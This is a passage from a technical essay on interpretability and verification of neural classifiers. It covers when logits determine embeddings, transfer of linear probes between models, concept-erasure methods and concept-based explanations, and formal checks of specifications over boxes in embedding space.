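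By Sevetlidis's criterion, some properties of the embedding can then be recovered from the logits. Let M contain only pairs that satisfy the theorem's conditions for a fixed d. The embeddings of two pairs in the same fibre differ by an invertible change of coordinates G, so a linear predicate that detects wheels in one has an exact counterpart in the other. The statement "some linear probe can detect wheels" therefore has the same truth value throughout each fibre. Cosines and margins can still vary, because G need not be a rotation. Appending q(x) to the embedding does not give a counterexample, because the resulting column of zeros in the head violates the rank condition.

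If the heads have constant terms, the embeddings may also differ by a fixed shift, so that e′(x) = Ge(x) + b. If only the softmax probabilities agree, the result requires the differences between class vectors to span the space, so there must be at least d + 1 classes. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) derives the equivalent condition on the head after subtracting the average class vector from every row. The softmax result is older than Lee and Kondor's paper. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) states a version of it and credits several earlier works.

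The rank condition excludes most of the classifiers discussed so far:

| Model | Outputs | Embedding size | Can the head have full column rank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| smile classifier on CelebA | at most 2 | 512 | no |
| ResNet18 on RIVAL10 | 10 | 512 | no |
| standard ResNet18 on ImageNet | 1,000 | 512 | yes |
| GPT-2 Small | 50,257 | 768 | yes |

A 10 × 512 head has rank at most 10, so at least 502 independent directions are head-null, meaning the ten logits don't constrain them. Having enough classes makes full rank possible but doesn't guarantee it, so *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) treats full rank as a condition on the model more than on the data.

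The RIVAL10 classifier's encoder came from a network with 1,000 ImageNet classes. If that network's head has full rank and its embeddings span the space, its 1,000 logits determine the embedding up to an invertible affine map. The ten RIVAL10 logits do not, although both heads take the same embedding as input.

### Almost equal is a different matter

Two trained networks never have exactly equal logits, so Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version. Let σ be the smallest singular value of W′, which is the smallest factor by which W′ stretches any vector. If the average of ‖W′e′(x) − We(x)‖² over the inputs is at most ε², then the average of ‖e′(x) − Ge(x)‖² is at most ε²/σ², where again G = LW, and L is here the pseudoinverse of W′. This holds because the embedding error equals L applied to the logit error, and L stretches a vector by at most 1/σ.

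The bound is only useful if σ isn't too small. With σ = 0.01, a typical logit difference of 0.1 still allows a typical embedding error of 10. In GPT-2 Small, even if the last layer has full rank, the logits hardly constrain the embedding along the dozen or so directions that barely affect them.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two softmax models' probabilities can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating their embeddings. In their construction, the embeddings for each class cluster near its class vector. The second model rearranges the clusters and moves each class vector with its cluster, so both models predict the same classes. Lengthening the class vectors then pushes both models' probabilities for those classes towards 1.

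An example with five classes shows what this can do to a concept. Let every image of a class have the same two-dimensional embedding of length 1, and let the class vector point the same way with length 20. The two models place the classes at these angles:

| Class | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| truck | 0° | 0° |
| car | 72° | 144° |
| ship | 144° | 288° |
| cat | 216° | 72° |
| frog | 288° | 216° |

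Both models assign the correct class a probability of about 0.999998 for every image. Their predictions differ only in which classes share the remaining two millionths. For a truck image, these classes are car and frog in model A, and ship and cat in model B.

In model A, the three vehicles are next to each other, so a straight line separates them from the animals, and "vehicle" is a linear predicate. In model B, the line segment from truck to car crosses the one from cat to frog, so no straight line can separate vehicles from animals, and there is no linear predicate for "vehicle".

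This doesn't contradict Lee and Kondor, because the two models' logits are far apart. For a picture of a truck, the car logit is 6.2 in model A and −16.2 in model B, but softmax turns both into probabilities close to zero. With the models' logit differences, Lee and Kondor's bound allows a typical embedding error of about 1.4, which is larger than the length of the embeddings.

Two models can therefore both have almost zero training loss and still represent the classes very differently. Nielsen and colleagues found substantially different embeddings in CIFAR-10 models that performed similarly well, and traced the difference to a similar mechanism. They also define a distance based on log-probabilities that does bound the difference between embeddings. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar embeddings. *Logit Distance Bounds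 Representational Similarity* (2026) also studies approximate agreement, again for models with more labels than embedding dimensions.

### Comparing only what the probes can detect

Lee and Kondor have a second result that doesn't require the whole embeddings to match. It compares only the probe-visible quotient, in which two embeddings count as the same point if their difference lies in the probe-invisible subspace of a family of linear probes. If the probes' vectors are the rows of a matrix A, the quotient's dimension is the rank of A, and the scores Az identify the point z maps to.

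If the family in the three-dimensional example consists of the two class vectors, the quotient keeps z₁ and z₂ and drops z₃, so (2, 1, 0.5) and (2, 1, −3) become the same point. Adding the probe for wheels > ears raises the rank of A to 3, so no direction is invisible and the two embeddings are different points again.

Suppose that two models have families of probes that produce the same set of score functions on the inputs. Lee and Kondor prove that, if no nonzero probe in either family scores zero on every input, an invertible linear map between the two quotients takes each input's point in one to its point in the other. The map exists because an input's scores determine its point in the quotient, and the scores are the same in both models. The two embeddings may still have different sizes and contain unrelated information in the invisible directions.

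This removes the appended q(x) from the comparison as long as no probe uses it. But it doesn't answer Sevetlidis's objection for concepts. If the family includes a wheels probe, the theorem assumes that both models can produce the same wheels scores. Equal predictions don't guarantee that, so someone has to check it on the embeddings.

As a practical test, Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B to detect sentiment, toxicity, jailbreaking attempts and similar properties of text. They used unlabeled texts to align Qwen's quotient with that of another developer's model, Mistral-7B. The sentiment probe had an AUROC of 0.975 on Qwen and 0.972 when transferred to Mistral. The jailbreaking probe's AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.669, so some concepts evidently transfer between models much better than others.

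They also transferred a probe for privacy violations that was almost entirely outside the span of a smaller family of eight probes. Its AUROC on Mistral was 0.677 through the quotient and 0.929 through a linear map between the full hidden states. Lee and Kondor regard the lower figure as a useful warning that the family doesn't cover the concept. It is not evidence that Mistral lacks the information, since the full map evidently preserved it.

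### A fixed network has definite concept scores

These results don't make a predicate ambiguous once the network and the rule for the concept are fixed. For a given encoder e, vector a and number β, the score a·e(x) + β is a definite number for every input x. A specification that Mangal and colleagues prove for their ResNet18 is true of that network, even if another network with identical logits violates it. Sevetlidis's criterion allows for this, because measuring the embedding distinguishes pairs that the predictions cannot.

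The objection limits what one can infer from a predicate's truth value. In the augmented CelebA network, a probe can read eyeglasses perfectly from the appended number. Statements about eyeglasses and smiling have definite truth values there, and some may hold for all the test images because of how the photographs were chosen. But the head gives the appended number zero weight, so changing it from 0 to 1 would not affect any smile logit.

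## A concept matters only if erasing it changes the prediction

Changing the appended number and checking the smile logits is a simple version of the test that Canizales and colleagues propose. They edit z to erase a concept, run the head on the edited vector, and check whether the predicted class changes.

A concept can be easiest to read from the embeddings at one layer, while erasing it changes predictions most at another. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT, a language model, one layer at a time. This damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 11, although linear probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers.

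### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Erasing concepts one at a time can miss some that matter. Suppose a model that chooses between truck and cat predicts truck for an image. Without the concepts wheels and metallic, the truck logit minus the cat logit would be −2. Each concept adds 3 to this difference, so with both it is 4. Erasing either one leaves a difference of 1, and the model still predicts truck. Erasing both changes the prediction to cat.

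Canizales and colleagues therefore look for two kinds of concept sets. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that suffices for the prediction. If the edit keeps these concepts, erasing any or all of the others doesn't change the prediction. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if no smaller set within it has the same property. In the example, {wheels} and {metallic} are the abductive explanations, and {wheels, metallic} is the only contrastive one.

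Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. A set of concepts suffices for the prediction exactly when no set of concepts outside it changes the prediction when erased. The abductive explanations are therefore the minimal sets that share at least one concept with every contrastive explanation. XpEnum, one of the paper's search algorithms, uses this relationship to find both kinds together.

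A concept can also affect the logits without belonging to any explanation, because the test only registers changes of class.

### Three ways to erase a concept

An affine map sends the classifier's embedding to CLIP's space, where the edits are made, and a second affine map sends the edited vector back to the classifier's head. In the formulas below, z is the embedding in CLIP's space and C is the matrix whose columns are the concept vectors c₁, …, cₙ.

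Orthogonal erasure, which Canizales and colleagues introduce, looks for the vector r closest to z that has cⱼ·r = 0 for every erased concept and cⱼ·r = cⱼ·z for every other concept in the vocabulary. The solution is

r = z − CG⁺s, with G = CᵀC.

Here G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, and s lists the scores cⱼ·z of the erased concepts, with zeros for the rest.

Suppose the vector for wheels is (1, 0), the vector for metallic is (0.6, 0.8), and z = (2, 1), so both scores are 2. Orthogonal erasure of wheels gives (0, 2.5), which lowers the wheels score to 0 and keeps the metallic score at 2. A simple projection, which sets the first coordinate to 0, would give (0, 1) and lower the metallic score to 0.8. To avoid this, orthogonal erasure moves the embedding by 2.5 instead of 2. If the two concept vectors had a cosine of 0.99, it would have to move the embedding about seven times as far as the simple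 projection.

The method protects only the concepts in the vocabulary, and it preserves their dot products but not their cosines. It also can't satisfy contradictory requirements, such as erasing one concept while keeping another that has the same vector.

The second method comes from Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. It approximates z by a sum of a few concept vectors, choosing weights w ≥ 0 that minimise

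‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁.

The second term penalises large weights and makes most weights zero. Erasing a concept means setting its weight to zero and adding up the remaining vectors.

This removes the erased concept from the sum, but its score may not be zero. In the example, (2, 1) is 1.25 times the wheels vector plus 1.25 times the metallic vector. Dropping the wheels term leaves (0.75, 1), which still has a wheels score of 0.75, and lowers the metallic score from 2 to 1.25. SpLiCE also discards everything in z that the concept vectors don't capture.

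Bhalla and colleagues state conditions under which such a decomposition exists: each image involves few concepts, CLIP encodes only the concepts, it does so linearly, and its image and text encoders agree. They don't expect these conditions to hold exactly. When they erased glasses from the embeddings of CelebA faces, accuracy at recognising glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

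The third method, LEACE, uses images with labels for the concept. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance matrix of the embeddings, and let m be the average embedding of images with the concept minus the average without it. For a single yes-or-no concept and an invertible Σ, the formula of Belrose and colleagues reduces to

r = z − [mᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) / mᵀΣ⁻¹m] m.

LEACE moves every embedding along m, by an amount that depends on how strongly a linear predictor detects the concept in it. Afterwards, images with and without the concept have the same average embedding. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess under any convex loss. Among all affine edits with this property, LEACE changes the embeddings least on average. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE becomes an ordinary projection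 when μ is zero and Σ is the identity.

LEACE's guarantee applies to a population of images, so a particular image's concept score may still be nonzero after erasure. A nonlinear predictor may also still recover the concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) adds a second projection to remove more of the concept information, but it loses more of the other information as it keeps fewer dimensions.

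The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the averages and covariances, which was 500 images for Canizales and colleagues. The covariance matrix of 500 embeddings has rank at most 499, so it can't cover all 512 dimensions of CLIP's space. The erasure may therefore be much less effective on new images.

The measured importance of a concept depends on the erasure method. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model. Its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, another method that achieves linear guardedness. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69. They conclude that SAL alone would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech, because SAL damages more of the other information than LEACE does.

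### When the concept and the class go together

Most trucks have visible wheels and most animals don't, so the average difference m between images with and without wheels also contains much of the difference between trucks and animals. Erasing wheels along m may therefore change a truck prediction because it also erases "truck".

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear guardedness. Suppose an edit makes wheels linearly unreadable both among trucks and among other images. Then trucks have the same average embedding t with or without wheels, and other images have the same average o with or without wheels. Let p₁ be the share of trucks among images with wheels, and p₀ the share among images without. The averages for images with and without wheels then differ by

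(p₁ − p₀)(t − o).

If wheels is also unreadable over all images together, this difference must be zero. Since p₁ and p₀ differ, t must equal o, so no linear head can distinguish trucks from other images better than a constant guess. An edit like LEACE, which makes wheels unreadable overall, must therefore either remove the linear signal for trucks or leave wheels readable within a class.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes with four vision models. In every model, the erased attribute remained detectable among images with the same task label. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages separately within each task label. In chest X-rays, where chest tubes are closely tied to the diagnosis, TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier lost under LEACE. An erasure test based on TC-LEACE would come closer to measuring whether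 visible wheels matter among trucks.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, protect the task in another way. They look for the smallest linear edit P that satisfies

P Cov(z, c) = 0 and P Cov(z, y) = Cov(z, y),

where c is the concept label and y is the task label. The first condition gives linear guardedness, and the second preserves the covariance between embedding and task. The paper calls the method SPLICE, but later work calls it SPLINCE, which avoids confusion with SpLiCE. The solution requires that the directions to erase and the directions to protect have only the zero vector in common. With one concept and one yes-or-no task, the two covariance vectors must not be parallel.

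Holstege and colleagues also show that the choice between such methods matters when the head stays frozen, as it does in the erasure test, because projections that remove the same directions then generally lead to different predictions. If one instead refits a linear classifier after the edit, without regularisation, these projections all lead to the same predictions.

Holstege and colleagues tested frozen language models on sentences about professions to measure how strongly stereotypes and factual gender (as in "waitress") affected the choice between "he" and "she". In Llama 2 7B, one unit of the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7 before erasure, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 19.0, 7.7 and 13.4. The effect was stronger after SPLINCE than after LEACE in both models, but preserving the covariance didn't keep the model's use of the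 information constant. They have no theory of when SPLINCE should do better, and it sometimes fails in middle layers.

Protecting the task is also questionable when the aim is to explain a prediction. If y is the truck label, SPLINCE preserves the average difference between trucks and other images, which makes it harder for any erasure to change a truck prediction. A concept could then seem unimportant because the method protected the class.

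### One check instead of exponentially many

Checking directly that a set of concepts suffices requires a run for every way of keeping or erasing the other concepts, which comes to 2^290 runs for a set of ten from a vocabulary of 300. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that if the model predicts the original class with some concepts erased, restoring any of them does not change the prediction.

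By their Theorem 3.1, a set suffices under this assumption if and only if the prediction stays the same when everything outside the set is erased at once. One direction is trivial, since this is one of the cases that the definition covers. For the other direction, restoring the erased concepts one at a time leads from this case to every other case, and by monotonicity no step changes the prediction.

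Similarly, a set of concepts contains a subset whose erasure changes the prediction if and only if erasing the whole set changes the prediction. If erasing the whole set leaves the prediction unchanged, restoring some of its concepts cannot change it either.

The assumption can fail. Suppose the truck in the first example also has a score for tail, and keeping tail lowers the gap between truck and cat by 2.

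| Other concepts kept | Gap with tail erased | Gap with tail kept |
|---|---|---|
| wheels, metallic | 4 | 2 |
| wheels | 1 | −1 |
| metallic | 1 | −1 |
| none | −2 | −4 |

With only wheels kept, the gap is 1, so {wheels} passes the single check. But restoring tail lowers the gap to −1, and the model predicts cat, so {wheels} does not suffice. The only abductive explanation is {wheels, metallic}, and the contrastive explanations are {wheels} and {metallic}.

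For a linear head and orthogonal erasure, there is a simple condition that guarantees monotonicity. Let gⱼ be the j-th column of CG⁺. Orthogonal erasure subtracts (cⱼ·z)gⱼ for each erased concept, so restoring concept j adds this vector back, whichever other concepts are missing. If k is the predicted class and i is a rival, the gap between their logits changes by

aᵢⱼ = (cⱼ·z)(wₖ − wᵢ)·gⱼ.

If aᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every concept j and every rival i, restoring a concept never narrows a gap, so the head is monotonic for that image. The condition isn't necessary, because a wide gap can stay open even if some aᵢⱼ are negative. The map back from CLIP's space makes no difference, since an affine map followed by a linear head is also a linear head. In that case, wₖ and wᵢ are rows of the combined head. The argument assumes that no later step rescales the edited vector.

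The same formula makes it possible to check the full definition without assuming monotonicity. Against rival i, the worst case for class k keeps every concept outside the set X that has a negative aᵢⱼ and erases every other concept outside X. Let Dᵢ be the gap to rival i with the whole vocabulary erased. Then X suffices exactly when

Dᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ (over j in X) + Σ min(aᵢⱼ, 0) (over j outside X) > 0

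for every rival i. In the example, {wheels} gives −2 + 3 − 2 = −1 and fails, while {wheels, metallic} gives −2 + 6 − 2 = 2 and passes. With 300 concepts and nine rivals, this takes 2,700 values of aᵢⱼ per image.

Canizales and colleagues used the single check and measured how often monotonicity holds. For each group of images, they tested the 50 most widely applicable explanations of each kind on five images each, using orthogonal erasure. For abductive explanations, they restored ten random concepts one at a time, checking after each whether the original prediction remained. For contrastive explanations, they erased ten more concepts and checked whether the prediction still differed from the original. A dash means there were too few images.

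| Model and dataset | Images | Abductive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, RIVAL10 | deer | 87.8% | 88.8% |
| CLIP, RIVAL10 | equines mistaken for cars | – | 92.3% |
| ResNet18, RIVAL10 | cars | 72.2% | 87.2% |
| ResNet18, RIVAL10 | misclassified trucks | 65.5% | 93.9% |
| ResNet18, EuroSAT | annual crops | 70.9% | 72.0% |
| ResNet18, EuroSAT | rivers mistaken for annual crops | 52.5% | 90.0% |
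| VGG19, RIVAL10 | cats | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| VGG19, RIVAL10 | deer mistaken for cars | – | 83.4% |
| VGG19, EuroSAT | annual crops | 98.9% | 78.6% |
| VGG19, EuroSAT | lakes mistaken for pasture | 99.1% | 79.6% |

They argue that the prediction stays the same in the great majority of cases, which supports the single check in a probabilistic sense. This is a fair claim for VGG19 on EuroSAT but not for the rivers, where the rate was 52.5%. The full definition is also much stricter than these rates suggest, because a set fails if any one of the exponentially many combinations changes the prediction. Many of the reported abductive explanations are probably sufficient only when every other concept is missing.

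The assumption is unnecessary for minimal contrastive explanations. Suppose X is minimal under the full definition, so that erasing some part of X changes the prediction. That part must be X itself, because X would not be minimal if the part were smaller. Conversely, if erasing X changes the prediction but erasing any smaller part does not, X is minimal under the full definition.

Even with this definition settled, some search algorithms can miss minimal sets when monotonicity fails. XpEnum shrinks a set by trying to drop one concept at a time. With three or more classes, it can stop at a set that still contains a smaller explanation, because erasing the smaller set may give a different rival class the highest score. An exhaustive search through all sets of one or two concepts avoids this problem.

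### Coverage and odd concepts

The experiments cover five models: CLIP as a classifier, and a ResNet18 and a VGG19 (an older image network) for each of two datasets, RIVAL10 and EuroSAT. EuroSAT has 27,000 satellite images in ten land-use classes. Canizales and colleagues retrained only the last linear layer of the ResNets and VGGs. The vocabularies contain 150 to 300 common words, chosen mainly for the average size of their scores.

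They looked for explanations shared by many images, such as all correctly classified cars, using up to 700 images per group. They included only images whose prediction changed when they erased the whole vocabulary. For CLIP on RIVAL10, at least three quarters of the images met this condition with each method. For the remaining images, the 150 words in the vocabulary did not capture enough of what the prediction depends on.

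One search, using orthogonal erasure on the ResNet18, found about 1,600 contrastive explanations per correctly classified car image. But in each of the four groups in the main results, five or fewer explanations covered every image with at least one erasure method. Explanations with one or two concepts usually applied to more images than longer ones.

The single concept taxi was an abductive explanation for 86% of the car images. A negative score for flight was an abductive explanation for 88%, so keeping only the information that the picture doesn't resemble flight was enough for the model to predict car. Erasing civic (presumably the Honda model) with LEACE changed the prediction for 75% of the trucks that the ResNet18 misclassified.

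Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, labeled each concept as relevant or irrelevant to the class. An explanation is fully plausible under these labels if all its concepts with positive scores are relevant and all those with negative scores are irrelevant. Plausible explanations outnumbered implausible ones, but a substantial share of explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. CLIP did best and VGG19 worst, perhaps because the maps between VGG19 and CLIP were poorer.

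Some of the most common explanations are odd. For satellite images of annual crops, "plate" was a sufficient explanation for 99% of ResNet18's images. For VGG19, "modest" was sufficient for 96% of the images, "jacket" for 88% and "ghost" for 86%. CLIP's frequent explanations included "fairy" and "coal" for annual crops, and the combination of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea" for ships.

Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant concepts as signs of spurious reasoning. That explanation makes sense for water in pictures of ships, but it is less plausible for "jacket" in a satellite image of a field, which contains no jackets. The formula for aᵢⱼ suggests a simpler explanation. With orthogonal erasure, a concept has a large effect whenever its score is large and gⱼ has a large component along the difference between two class vectors, whatever word produced its vector. The test then shows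 that the head depends on a direction, but not that the direction means "jacket". Erasing random directions of similar strength, as Belrose and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The same caution applies to the paper's account of ambiguous words. For ships, one explanation combines a positive score for bay with a negative score for velvet. The paper suggests that the negative score for velvet rules out the other meaning of bay, a colour of horse. But any two concepts that together contribute enough to the ship logit can form an explanation, and the paper doesn't separately test this interpretation.

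### Erased embeddings and edited pictures

An embedding with a concept erased may not correspond to any real image. A contrastive explanation is true of the head, because the head computes a different class for that embedding. But the full model might still have predicted the same class if the original image had lacked the concept.

The maps between the two spaces add to this problem. To test them, Canizales and colleagues trained linear detectors on the original embeddings to output 1 for images with a concept and 0 for images without it. The table shows the horns detector's output in one test.

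| Model | Original embedding | Mapped to CLIP's space and back | Horns erased before mapping back | Wings erased before mapping back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

Erasing horns lowered the detector's output more than erasing wings, as it should. But the detector still responded to horns afterward, and for VGG19 the maps alone removed more than half of the original output. The test only requires erasure to reduce the detector's output, not to bring it to zero.

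In a similar test, Canizales and colleagues compared two ways of mapping embeddings back to the classifier's space. With a map learned from data, erasing the concept "wheels" lowered the wheels detector's output from 0.92 to 0.79. With the pseudoinverse of the original map, erasing it raised the output from 0.93 to 10.6. They chose the learned map and attribute the difference to erasure moving an embedding slightly outside its original distribution.

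They also edited pictures directly, using an image-generating model to remove the concepts in a contrastive explanation, such as the sea and freight around a ship or the driver and parking area around a car. They usually replaced these with white, but also tried putting ships on dirt or grass. The classifier's prediction stayed the same for 96% of the edited pictures, although erasing the same concepts from the embeddings had changed it.

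The edited pictures' embeddings still had positive scores for the removed concepts. Canizales and colleagues conclude that the encoder infers concepts from context, such as the sea from a ship, even on a white background. The scores may also mostly measure resemblance to the class, as Kazmierczak and colleagues found for object parts. Under either explanation, removing the sea from a picture did not bring the embedding's sea score to zero, so the erasure test did not predict how the whole classifier responds to that edit.

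## Over which embeddings must a specification hold?

The erasure test runs the head on vectors that may not be the embedding of any image, and formal verification has the same difficulty. Theorem 1 allows us to check the head alone over e(B), the set of embeddings of inputs in the scope B. If B is "all realistic photographs of trucks", nobody can write down e(B). Mangal and colleagues say that describing realistic data mathematically is an unsolved problem. They found that requiring a specification to hold for every possible input is too strong, because most inputs are noise and the check typically fails without a useful counterexample.

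A checker therefore picks a simpler region S of the embedding space and asks whether the specification holds at every vector in S. If so, the specification holds for every image whose embedding lies in S. The proof covers all of B only if S contains e(B). If the specification fails at some vector z in S, the counterexample is spurious unless some image in B has the embedding z.

Suppose an encoder produces only embeddings with z₁ − z₂ = 1. The truck logit is z₁ + z₂, the cat logit is 2z₂ − 1, and wheels > ears is true when z₁ > z₂. Three photographs have the embeddings (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3). For all three, the model predicts truck and wheels > ears is true. The smallest box around the three points lets z₁ range from 2 to 4 and z₂ from 1 to 3, so it contains (2.1, 3). At that point the truck logit is 5.1 and the cat logit is 5, so the head predicts truck, but wheels > ears is false. "If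 truck, then wheels > ears" therefore fails over the box, although no image violates it. A fourth photograph, with the embedding (5, 4), lies outside the box, so a proof over the box would not cover it.

### Boxes around the training images

For the ResNet18, Mangal and colleagues used boxes of this kind in 512 dimensions. They took a set of images, computed the embeddings, and recorded the smallest and largest value of each of the 512 features. They chose the set of images for a class in three ways:

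- all images that the model assigns to the class;
- only the images that it assigns to the class correctly;
- subsets of the class's images that share a pattern of neuron activity, with one box for each subset.

The subsets gave 11 boxes for truck and 10 for car. The idea is that the model may use different concepts to assign different images to the same class.

To test "if truck, then wheels > ears" over a box, the solver looks for a vector that the head classifies as a truck and for which ears scores at least as high as wheels. Let q₁ and q₂ be the text vectors for wheels and ears, scaled to length 1, and let Lᵢ and Uᵢ be the limits of the box. The solver maximises ε subject to

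Lᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ Uᵢ for every feature i,

(w_truck − wₖ)·z + (b_truck − bₖ) ≥ 0 for each of the nine other classes k,

u = Mz + d,

(q₂ − q₁)·u ≥ ε.

These constraints express the region, the predicted class, the alignment map and the negated predicate. They are all linear because the length of u has cancelled. The slack variable ε measures the violation as the largest amount by which ears can outscore wheels anywhere in the region. The program has only 1,025 variables, and SCIP, a general-purpose solver, took at most a few seconds for each specification. A head with several layers would need a more powerful solver.

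Without the nine class constraints, no solver would be necessary. The predicate's score is a·z + β with a = Mᵀ(q₁ − q₂), and its minimum over the box is

Σ min(aᵢLᵢ, aᵢUᵢ) + β.

Each feature moves to whichever end of its range lowers the score, and the class constraints barely change this. A linear program attains its optimum at a corner of the allowed region, and a corner in 512 dimensions needs 512 constraints that hold with equality. At most nine of these can be class constraints, so at least 503 features sit exactly at the smallest or largest value seen in any of the images. A photograph is very unlikely to have such an embedding.

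### Results for truck and car

The violations varied widely between specifications. For truck, "rectangular > patterned" had the smallest violation, and "wheels > colored-eyes" had a large one. Mangal and colleagues take this to suggest that the first is likely to hold when the model predicts truck and that the second is less likely to. But ε measures the worst violation and doesn't measure how often violations occur. Mangal and colleagues had also selected only predicates that hold for more than 95% of the training images.

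The scale of ε also varies between pairs of concepts. If two text vectors are close together, q₂ − q₁ is short, so every violation is small. Dividing ε by ‖q₂ − q₁‖ would give how far the mapped embedding lies beyond the boundary, which is easier to compare across pairs.

For every specification, boxes from correctly classified images had smaller violations than boxes from all images assigned to the class. Mangal and colleagues expected this, since a model that gets the class right should also satisfy more of the specifications. But the result could also come from using fewer images, because removing images can't enlarge a box, and the maximum over a smaller box can't be larger. Removing the same number of images at random would also have lowered the violations or left them unchanged. A comparison with random removal is needed to tell whether correctness matters.

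The boxes for subsets had even smaller violations, and different boxes satisfied different specifications. Two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes had no violations. In these boxes the lower and upper limits are equal for every feature, so each box contains a single embedding. Proving a specification over such a box only means checking it on one image, and the result extends only to other images with exactly the same embedding.

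Some of the violations in the larger boxes may be genuine. A predicate that holds for 97% of the training images fails for the other 3%. If the model assigns one of those images to the class, the box contains its embedding, so the specification cannot be proved over that box. One should therefore evaluate the specification on the images used to build the box before attributing violations to the choice of region.

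### Ties

The definition of predict(truck) requires truck to be the only class with the largest logit, but the constraint in the program also allows ties. This makes the region slightly too large, so proofs remain valid but the program can return a false counterexample. In the two-dimensional example, the largest violation is at (2, 3), where both logits are 5. By the definition, the model predicts neither class there, so the specification is vacuously true. The tie hardly matters in this case, because (2.1, 3) is a counterexample without one. In general, if the region contains any vector that the head assigns to truck without a tie, moving a little way from the tied vector towards that vector breaks the tie and preserves the violation.

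Ties between concepts cause the opposite error. The specification fails if wheels and ears score the same, but Mangal and colleagues encode its negation as "ears scores strictly higher than wheels", so a solver can find no solution even when a tie violates the specification. If the largest ε is negative, the specification holds everywhere in the region, but if it is exactly 0, someone has to examine the tied vectors. The published violation values don't distinguish these two cases, because they are apparently 0 whenever there is no violation.

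In their separate verification of CLIP, the class constraint is strict and agrees with the definition.

### How many images does a box cover?

The size of a box affects coverage as well as violations. Suppose that n training images determine the limits, and a new image comes from the same source. For any one feature, each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to have the largest value, and likewise the smallest. The new image therefore falls outside the recorded range with probability 2/(n + 1). RIVAL10 has about 2,100 training images per class, so on average a new truck image has

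512 × 2/2,101 ≈ 0.49

features out of range. If these events were independent, about 39% of new truck images would lie outside the box. The true share is probably lower, since unusual images tend to be unusual in several features at once. With 11 boxes of about 190 images each, the average rises to about five features per image, and few new images would be covered. Smaller violations in tighter boxes thus come at a price, and Mangal and colleagues don't report how many test images their boxes contain.

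For CLIP, they instead built boxes in which each feature could vary by up to γ standard deviations on either side of its mean for the class, with γ = 0.25, 1 or 2. The solver found a counterexample to every specification, even in the smallest boxes. The violation was about 0.3 for γ = 0.25 and about 6 for γ = 2.

These boxes probably leave out the embeddings of many real images and also include embeddings that are far too extreme. If the features are roughly normally distributed, about 4.6% of the values of each feature lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. An image then has, on average, 23 of its 512 features outside the largest box and 411 outside the smallest, however the features are correlated. Even in the smallest box, the worst corner would lower the predicate's score by 0.25 × √512, or 5.7, of its standard deviations if the features varied independently and affected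 the predicate equally. A predicate that holds for 95% of images has an average score only about 1.6 standard deviations above zero, so a counterexample is unsurprising.

Mangal and colleagues supported their choice of region by generating pictures from the mean embedding of a class, and the pictures for car had recognisable features of cars. But this tests the centre of the box, and the violations occur at its corners. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much as robustness proofs usually cover only a small neighbourhood of one input, and that the violations are often due to noise in the region.

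Boxes can do better when their shape follows the data. *NLP Verification* (2024) studies boxes in the embedding space of sentences, some built around altered versions of the original sentences. The verified boxes filled a tiny fraction of the space but contained up to 47.67% of newly generated sentences. They did somewhat better than cubes of the same volume.

### Verifying the last layers of a driving network

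Cheng and colleagues had faced the same choice of region in their driving network, where a small trained classifier detects bends from a late layer. They distinguish three regions for that layer. Using the whole space is always sound, but it is usually too large for anything to be proved over it. A smaller region is still sound if an analysis of the earlier layers guarantees that no input can leave it. The region they used in practice contains only the values seen in training, so it has no such guarantee.

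When verification started from all possible pixel values, it always produced counterexamples, but experts rejected these images because they lacked texture or were otherwise too unrealistic. Soundness for all inputs was therefore considered of little value. A region built from training data excludes much of this noise, but it doesn't guarantee that a new road image will fall inside the region.

Their runtime monitor closes that gap by warning when a value leaves the recorded range. Cheng and colleagues argue that the monitor is useful even without a proof, since an extreme value in a late layer suggests that the training data were incomplete or that the car has left the conditions it was designed for. Their data came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway in varying weather. The monitor can't detect a strange image whose values stay within the ranges, but the proof still covers it.

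The learned bend detector introduces a second gap, which the monitor does not close. Every road image falls into one of four groups:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Detector says yes | α | β |
| Detector says no | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

Here γ is unrelated to the box size above. The proof covers every image in the top row that stays within the monitored region. The network can therefore make a forbidden steering suggestion on a bend, without a warning from the monitor, only if the detector misses the bend. The probability of such a suggestion is at most γ, so the guarantee has probability 1 − γ. False alarms, which have probability β, only make the proof harder. Cheng and colleagues add the condition that the network behaved safely on all the data used to train the detector.

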